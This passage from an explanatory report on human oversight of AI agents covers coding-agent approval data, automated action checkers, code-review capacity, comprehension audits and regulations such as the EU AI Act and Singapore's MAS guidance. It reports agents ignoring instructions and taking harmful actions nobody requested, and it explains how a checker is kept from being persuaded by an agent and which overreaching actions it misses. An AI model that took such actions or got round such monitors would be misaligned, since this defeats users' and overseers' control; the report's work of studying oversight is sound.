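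The developers described four forms of oversight. The table matches them to the stages of the Northmere example, but this matching is not part of the study.

| Form of oversight | What developers did | Stages it covers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control set beforehand | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete | Before the plan, though it also limits later actions | Agents sometimes ignored the instructions |
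| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into small parts | Plan | Developers could not tell how much detail the agent needed |
| Live monitoring | Watched the agent's log and stopped it if something looked wrong | First output to comparison and revision | An agent that had gone off track often did not recover |
| Review afterwards | Read the changed code and ran tests | Finished output, before release | Code written by an agent was harder to understand, and every revision needed another review |

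Participants rarely monitored an agent live, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They therefore paid little attention to the middle of the pipeline, including retrieval and evidence admission, where the Northmere agent went wrong. This may matter less for software, because a developer can test the finished program.

Several developers had moved much of their effort to the planning stage. One settled the requirements, the technical specification and a full implementation plan before the agent wrote any code, because checking every step took too long. This can prevent the agent from misunderstanding the task, a problem Wang and colleagues found in some failed runs.

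When they reviewed finished work, developers used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed summaries, function names or diagrams instead of reading the code.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject.

In the earlier experiments, some agents carried out sensible plans badly, and one wrote tests based on its mistaken assumption. One interview participant asked two agents the same question and trusted the answer more if they agreed, although both could have relied on the same bad source. Tests are the safest of the four shortcuts if a person has checked them. One developer argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then ignore the code.

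Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as a necessary response to the workload, not as laziness. That seems fair, but interviews cannot show how many errors the shortcuts let through. The participants were also experienced users at well-funded companies, so people with less expertise may find oversight harder.

### Approving, interrupting and switching off approval

Usage logs record what people do, so the evidence does not depend on their memory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, the default setting required users to approve each action. A session counts as fully auto-approved if the agent runs without any manual approval. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and an interruption is when a user stops it before it finishes.

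| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. Part of the rise in interruptions may follow directly from that change in approvals, since a user who approves every action can refuse one and has less need to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions and people who give up early may also have differed from the start.

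The number of interruptions is a poor measure of errors caught because users also interrupt for other reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. The agent also stopped itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. Stopping to ask helps only if the agent recognises its own uncertainty, and the Northmere agent showed no uncertainty when it replaced the correct figure.

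Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents built by its customers. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%). Claude made these judgments from the context of each action. A person counted as involved may not have checked the action, and Anthropic cannot see reviews that customers do later in their own systems.

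Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with permission checks switched off. When the checks were on, users approved 97% of requests to take an action. They weren't necessarily careless, since nearly all of those requests may have been harmless. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Although some of those rejections were probably about preferences rather than mistakes, they suggest that people pay more attention when a request involves a real decision. That favours a few substantial checkpoints over many small ones.

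Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The block rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests, which fits Mitchell and colleagues' argument about approval fatigue.

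Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, and developers who could lose their own data would probably do better.

### How the automatic check works

Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate model to check potentially harmful actions before they take effect. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this checker reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, because these may contain planted instructions. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system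 escalates to the user.

In an early test, the checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

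Automatic approval became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The checker screens only for dangerous or unauthorised actions and does not assess whether the work is correct. It might stop the Northmere agent from overwriting an approved report, but it would not check whether the $389 million figure in a new one was correct.

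Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval, the agent took at least one seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This is consistent with the experiment but adds little evidence, because users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

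The main weakness of all this evidence is that Anthropic is measuring its own product, often with its own model as the judge, and gains commercially if long unsupervised runs look safe. As a partial exception, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. They usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. But Claude again classified the conversations, and nobody could read them to check its classifications.

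### More changes than people can review

The best field evidence on review capacity comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main program.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the earlier level. Not all of this was due to AI. Their main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same months, is an increase of about 1.46 times. Review changed at least as much:

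| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's pull requests increased 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them increased only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Automated reviewers took on much of the remaining reviews, and late in the period the company began to let AI approve some changes.

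The percentages understate the growth in work without human review. If total volume tripled while the share of pull requests without human review rose from 11% to 32%, the number of such pull requests rose about ninefold. People commented on roughly 1.7 times as many changes as before, but total volume grew faster.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, or may have just clicked approve, and the records cannot distinguish the two. Careful review remained slow. Among changes with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise. The company kept up mainly by sending fewer changes through this queue.

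Human review declined for both AI-written code and other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as others to get a human review. Once a person had started reviewing them, the AI-labelled pull requests also took about 20% longer to merge.

In open-source projects, review speed is a poor measure of review quality, because a fast merge may mean that a change was easy to check or that nobody checked it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, possibly because the changes were smaller or more focused, though pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review, and that contributors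 with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members did.

### Why few reverts don't prove that review held up

At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. These results are consistent with the automated reviewers doing the job as well as people had, but they don't prove it.

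The merge rate cannot support that conclusion, because it records what the review process decided, and a more lenient process would also merge most changes. Reverts are more informative because they come later, but people revert a change only after noticing a fault. If 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty and people notice half of the faulty ones, there will be 10 reverts. There will also be 10 if 40 are faulty and people notice a quarter. With fewer people reading the code, faults may well take longer to notice.

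Developers may also fix a fault instead of reversing the change. Bug fixes per developer rose to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes addressed old faults or new ones, but they did check whether AI-authored changes led to more repairs. Within a week of such a change, the developer responsible was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. These developers seem to have been busier in general, with no clear excess of repairs.

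He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The data don't support a stronger conclusion, because reverts and early fixes do not capture outages, security holes or code that becomes harder to maintain. The company could estimate the escape probability by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of merged changes, or by planting errors before review.

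The company was also unusually supportive of AI. It set no limits on the use of AI tools and had many new projects. A company that adopts AI more slowly may have more time to adjust its reviews.

### What a sign-off certifies

AI developers face the same problem in building their own models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The paper also collects public statements about what human approval of this work involves.

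Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. It defines this as Claude completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the results. The person does not have to understand the code. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says that Anthropic has reached a stage of AI adoption in which automated reviews check the work and people step in only for exceptions. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Cherny's and Selsam's statements are individual accounts and do not show how much code people at either company read.

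Both companies publish figures on how often people intervene in an agent's work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can intervene without understanding what the agent wrote, simply because the run has failed. A low intervention rate is also ambiguous, because the agent may be reliable or the supervisor may be inattentive.

One proposal is the comprehension audit, which works like the oral examination of a thesis. An independent auditor selects a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Together, they must thoroughly understand its design and how the code behaves, and be familiar with its main results. They need not explain why a model behaves as it does, because often nobody can. If they fail, they must stop developing that work, and any release that depends on it, until they have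 fixed the problem.

Expecting an audit might also make people review more carefully. In a 1996 experiment cited by Bodkin and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. An audit still tests the reviewers rather than the work, so someone could explain a program well and have missed the fault in it. An audit would probably have helped with Northmere, because an analyst who had to explain why the figure changed from $412 million to $389 million would have needed to look at both sources.

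### Autonomy and checking in research agents

AI research agents may do everything from proposing an idea to writing the paper, and the available check depends heavily on the stage. Running a program can show whether it works, but no comparable test shows whether an idea is new or a conclusion follows from the results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 24 such systems, mostly for computing research, and recorded what each made available for checking its claims.

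| What the system's developers provided | Share of 24 systems |
|---|---|
| Program code | 83% |
| Random seeds or execution traces, which help others reproduce a run | 38% |
| Any method for checking whether a finding was new | 38% |

More autonomous systems did not have stronger checks. Nine systems could run the whole research loop, using the results of one experiment to choose the next. In seven of them, the only check inside the loop was a mechanical rerun of the work. An eighth had a check that its developers described but nobody outside had confirmed. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system from 2020, had an externally validated check inside the loop. It predates agents based on language models and relies on physical measurements.

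The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample is small. Ding and colleagues also report that a second person's classifications agreed less with the original ones on autonomy and novelty than on released material. A missing disclosure doesn't prove that a developer skipped the check, but an outside reviewer can use only what the developer releases.

The survey's historical examples suggest a better design. FunSearch, a system that proposes programs for mathematical problems, keeps only those that pass an automatic evaluation. ChemCrow's developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish the chemistry agent's correct results from flawed ones. Physical experiments can also leave room for doubt, as when A-Lab, an automated laboratory, reported dozens of new inorganic compounds and later scrutiny raised questions about how it had identified them.

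In *Research with AI Agents*, Lotz and Wenzel (2026) likewise conclude that delegation works best when people can set the criterion for success beforehand. They think agents' traces are usually too long for a person to review. For their own article, they had an agent search the literature and support its assessments with exact quotations, then read every cited work themselves. They found occasional mistakes, including one-sided assessments and wrong author names. The human check took place where a source enters the argument, much like evidence admission, but they still had to do all the reading.

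### Two cases with an outside check

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two research questions from unpublished machine-learning work. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who had done the original work then examined the results and rejected both. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

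These reviewers had an unusual advantage because they had already worked on the same questions. They could compare an agent's result with evidence the agent had not supplied, and the agent could not have copied a published answer. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and the reviewers may have favoured their own approach. Still, the outcome shows that working code is weak evidence for a research conclusion, since a check that only ran the agents' programs could have missed the problems the reviewers objected to.

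Mathematics allows a much stronger automatic check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. A small program at the core of Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved. It applies the same rules to every line, so fatigue and persuasive writing don't affect the result.

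If Lean accepts a complete proof that uses only standard axioms, the formal statement is almost certainly true, but it may not match the claim in the manuscript. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A formula that uses this subtraction may be provable in Lean but false in ordinary arithmetic. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. Lean would accept a proof that every number that is both even and odd is greater than a million, because there are no such numbers.

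A mathematician needs to check that the formal Lean statement, including every definition and assumption it relies on, matches the claim in words. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, although definitions in advanced fields can be long and subtle. The mathematician must also judge whether the result is new and worth knowing, which Lean cannot do.

The manuscripts without formal proofs need a full review. OpenAI said these results could contain errors, according to The Next Web. Approval by another AI system would not be enough, as the number-theory paper Liu described shows.

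## What laws, regulators and professional guidance require

In finance, medicine and several other fields, laws and regulators influence how closely people check work. Lawmakers can require a checkpoint that nobody has tested, so a rule is not evidence that review works. Rules are still worth comparing on the stage at which review happens, who does it, what the reviewer must be able to see, and how anyone would find out whether it catches errors.

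### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding law, but many of its requirements apply only to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring, assessing people's credit and controlling borders, and systems in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that reports a manufacturer's costs, as in the Northmere example, would probably not be high-risk.

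Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
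- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The list covers what overseers can do, but not when they should do it. For an agent that plans, searches and revises, either a reviewer at every hand-off or a single reviewer at the end might comply, if the arrangement suits the system's risk, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require that they see the source pages behind it. Under a similar rule, the Northmere analyst could have the power to reverse the change to $389 million but, without seeing those pages, no reason to do so.

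The provision on automation bias is also limited, because someone can know about the tendency and still miss a wrong figure. Providers must assess which oversight measures their system needs and include the assessment in its technical documentation. But the Act doesn't set a maximum probability of reviewers missing an error or require tests with planted errors.

Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. One of them can be the person operating the system, according to the Act's recitals, which explain its provisions. The Act doesn't specify what evidence the two must examine,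 or whether the second person may know the first one's verdict, though knowing it can affect how many errors the second person catches.

The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. It also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if double verification is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are likely to be major users of remote identification, so this exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect.

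None of these requirements applies yet, so there is no enforcement record to show how authorities will interpret Article 14 for agents. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### Singapore's guidance for finance

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published two relevant documents in 2026. It developed the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with financial institutions and technology firms and published them on 3 July. SAFR is a proposal and, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

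SAFR is for agents that act on their own instead of making recommendations for a person to review. Fintech News Singapore gives payments, trading orders and credit approvals as examples. According to Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper*, the premise is that agents work too fast for people to intervene in practice, so institutions need real-time safeguards that keep agents within preset limits. The table applies SAFR's three main subjects to an invented agent that pays a firm's suppliers.

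| Subject | What SAFR covers | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | What the agent may do, and how the institution assesses each action before it takes effect | The agent may pay known suppliers up to $10,000 |
| Escalation | When a person becomes involved | A $40,000 payment to a new supplier goes to a manager |
| Records | What the institution keeps for review, accountability and correcting mistakes | The invoice, the limit that applied and the manager's decision |

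A payment can be within the agent's limits and still be wrong because the agent misread the invoice. Checking only whether the agent has authority to pay would not catch that error.

The second document, the Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, is final. MAS issued it on 7 October 2026, and its supervisory expectations apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Failing to follow MAS guidelines is not an offence in itself, but MAS may consider it when assessing an institution's risk.

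The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that financial institutions should have their governance, AI inventories and risk assessments ready by October 2027. A year later, they should be able to test and monitor their AI systems and keep them under human control. The risk assessments cover the system's autonomy and the consequences of poor performance. Credit and insurance decisions need stricter controls, while basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails.

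Under the November 2025 draft of the guidelines, institutions were to allow for automation bias and decision fatigue in human reviewers and to document interventions, according to Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*. The draft also made the degree of human oversight a factor in assessing risk, according to Hogan Lovells. If having a reviewer lowers a system's risk rating, a reviewer who misses most errors could make the system appear safer than it is and lead the institution to apply fewer other controls.

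MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that the industry still needs evidence on where human intervention catches serious problems and where it only adds delay. He cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. This is one vendor's opinion and one example, but it shows that banks have a financial reason to find out which checkpoints work.

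### VITAL and drug development

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to validate agents that help plan and run clinical trials. The researchers work at AstraZeneca, the clinical-research company IQVIA, NVIDIA and the University of California, Irvine. Their framework has no regulatory force.

One review compared existing regulations and standards, including the EU AI Act and joint principles from the American and European medicines regulators. These rules and standards covered risk, data quality and monitoring fairly well, but set no minimum requirements for securing hand-offs between agents or reconstructing an agent's steps. The research literature had a similar gap, since only 5 of the 113 sources reviewed dealt with limits on autonomy and approval gates.

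Their main argument about placement is that a late reviewer can reject an implausible recommendation but may be unable to see what went wrong earlier. Suppose an agent ranks hospitals as sites for a trial. One component reads the trial plan correctly and another retrieves the right enrolment history, but the hand-off leaves out each hospital's current capacity. The ranking looks reasonable, and the reviewer cannot detect the omission unless the review screen shows that the capacity data is missing. A search that misses an important document causes the same problem.

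A gate can also come too early to give the reviewer much control over what the agent does next. Burugupalli and colleagues therefore consider oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent or contain the harm. Their view rests on argument rather than measurement, but it is consistent with the finding that wrong numbers were harder to detect by the last stage of the financial pipeline.

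The paper applies the framework to four systems and places review gates where important choices enter the work. For a system that analyses how common a disease is and how doctors treat it, people approve the research question, the definition of the patient group, the analysis plan and the final report. The first three approvals come before there is a final result to review.

The amount of testing and documentation depends on a risk score:

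R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact.

*A* runs from 1, for an agent that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The other terms are multipliers that start at 1 and rise to 1.5 for work that is hard to reverse or hard to explain, and to 3 for direct effects on patient care. The disease-analysis agent plans its own steps, so *A* is 8. Its work is easy to reverse and explain but could affect patients indirectly, so its score is 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, just enough to count as high risk.

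Burugupalli and colleagues calculate this score before considering controls, so adding a reviewer cannot lower it. They treat human review as one of the controls that need testing, which avoids the possible weakness in Singapore's draft.

The score is less dependable. The multipliers are illustrative, and when the researchers tried a set with smaller differences between the levels, three of the four systems moved down a risk category. Two of the four systems exist at AstraZeneca and the others are hypothetical. The researchers have not yet shown that the framework catches more faults than current practice. They plan to test it on three to five systems over 12 to 18 months, and may measure how many known types of failure the validation detects.

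The European Commission's 2025 consultation draft of Annex 22, its guidance on AI in medicine manufacturing, is more restrictive. It would exclude generative models from critical uses. If a company tests another type of model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, the draft would have the company monitor that person's performance as it would any other manual process. This comes closer than Article 14 to testing the reviewer, but the draft does not cover where to place review in a multi-step agent pipeline.

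### Approval graded by consequence

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud-computing company, gives more practical instructions in AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. This is a vendor's document, and AWS sells the tools it recommends. AWS warns that sending every action to a person leads to approvals without real scrutiny, so the level of approval should depend on what the action could do:

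| Action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Reading data | None |
| Low-risk changes | One reviewer |
| Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders | Stricter approval, which may need several reviewers or a separate communication channel |

The level can also depend on whether a request comes at an unusual time or during a sudden increase in requests. AWS recommends that ordinary code make the final classification. A malicious web page could cause a language model to classify a dangerous action as low-risk, but it could not change how a fixed rule classifies a payment.

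A reviewer should receive the proposed action, its possible consequences, the data sources and the agent's reasoning. If nobody responds in time, the system should send the request to someone else or fall back to a safe option, usually blocking the action. The log should record who decided, what they decided and when. A reviewer can approve a routine operation in advance, but only for a specific command or resource, and the team must be able to revoke that approval.

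For Northmere, the agent could read the outdated data site without approval, and review would begin when it tried to change the report. The reviewer would at least have access to both sources, but the agent's reasoning could make a wrong change seem sensible, as a plausible process did in the Microsoft studies.

AWS also recommends looking for signs of reviewer fatigue, but does not explain how to measure missed errors.

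### Placing review by consequence or by where errors enter

These documents rely mainly on consequences, although VITAL also considers where errors enter and whether the reviewer can see them.

| Document | Status | Main basis for review | Treatment of retrieved data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | The system's use and risk | Users must ensure that input data they control is relevant |
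| MAS guidelines | Final supervisory expectations | Consequences and autonomy | Data management is one of the general controls |
| SAFR | Proposal | The action the agent is about to take | The focus is on actions |
| VITAL | Researchers' proposal | Consequences, autonomy and whether failures are visible | Approved sources and tests of retrieval |
| AWS guide | Vendor's advice | Consequences of the action | The reviewer receives the data sources |

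It is practical for regulators to base general rules on consequences, because they can know in advance that a payment matters more than a draft, but not which step in a particular bank's pipeline fails most often. However, the value of a check also depends on factors other than harm, such as how often errors reach the check, and a firm has to measure these for its own pipeline.

Rules based on consequences also tend to require human review just before an action. This is necessary for payments and deletions, but a research agent may take dozens of harmless steps before it produces a report that somebody relies on. If reading never needs approval, nobody has to review how the agent searched or which evidence it accepted.

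Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to ensure that input data under their control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The Act's definition of input data includes data that a system acquires directly, which probably covers web pages an agent finds, so the rule could apply to them. But relevance is a weak test of evidence, because a page can be relevant and still be outdated, as the page about Northmere was.

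VITAL has the most detailed checks on retrieval, including a register of approved sources, tests of whether the agent cites relevant information, and tests with missing or conflicting data. For a system that forecasts trial enrolment, Burugupalli and colleagues also recommend limits on how old the data may be. A similar limit could have stopped the Northmere agent from using the 2024 figure. But their retrieval checks do not test whether two agreeing sources have the same origin. Neither VITAL nor the AWS guide requires approval each time new evidence replaces an earlier answer.
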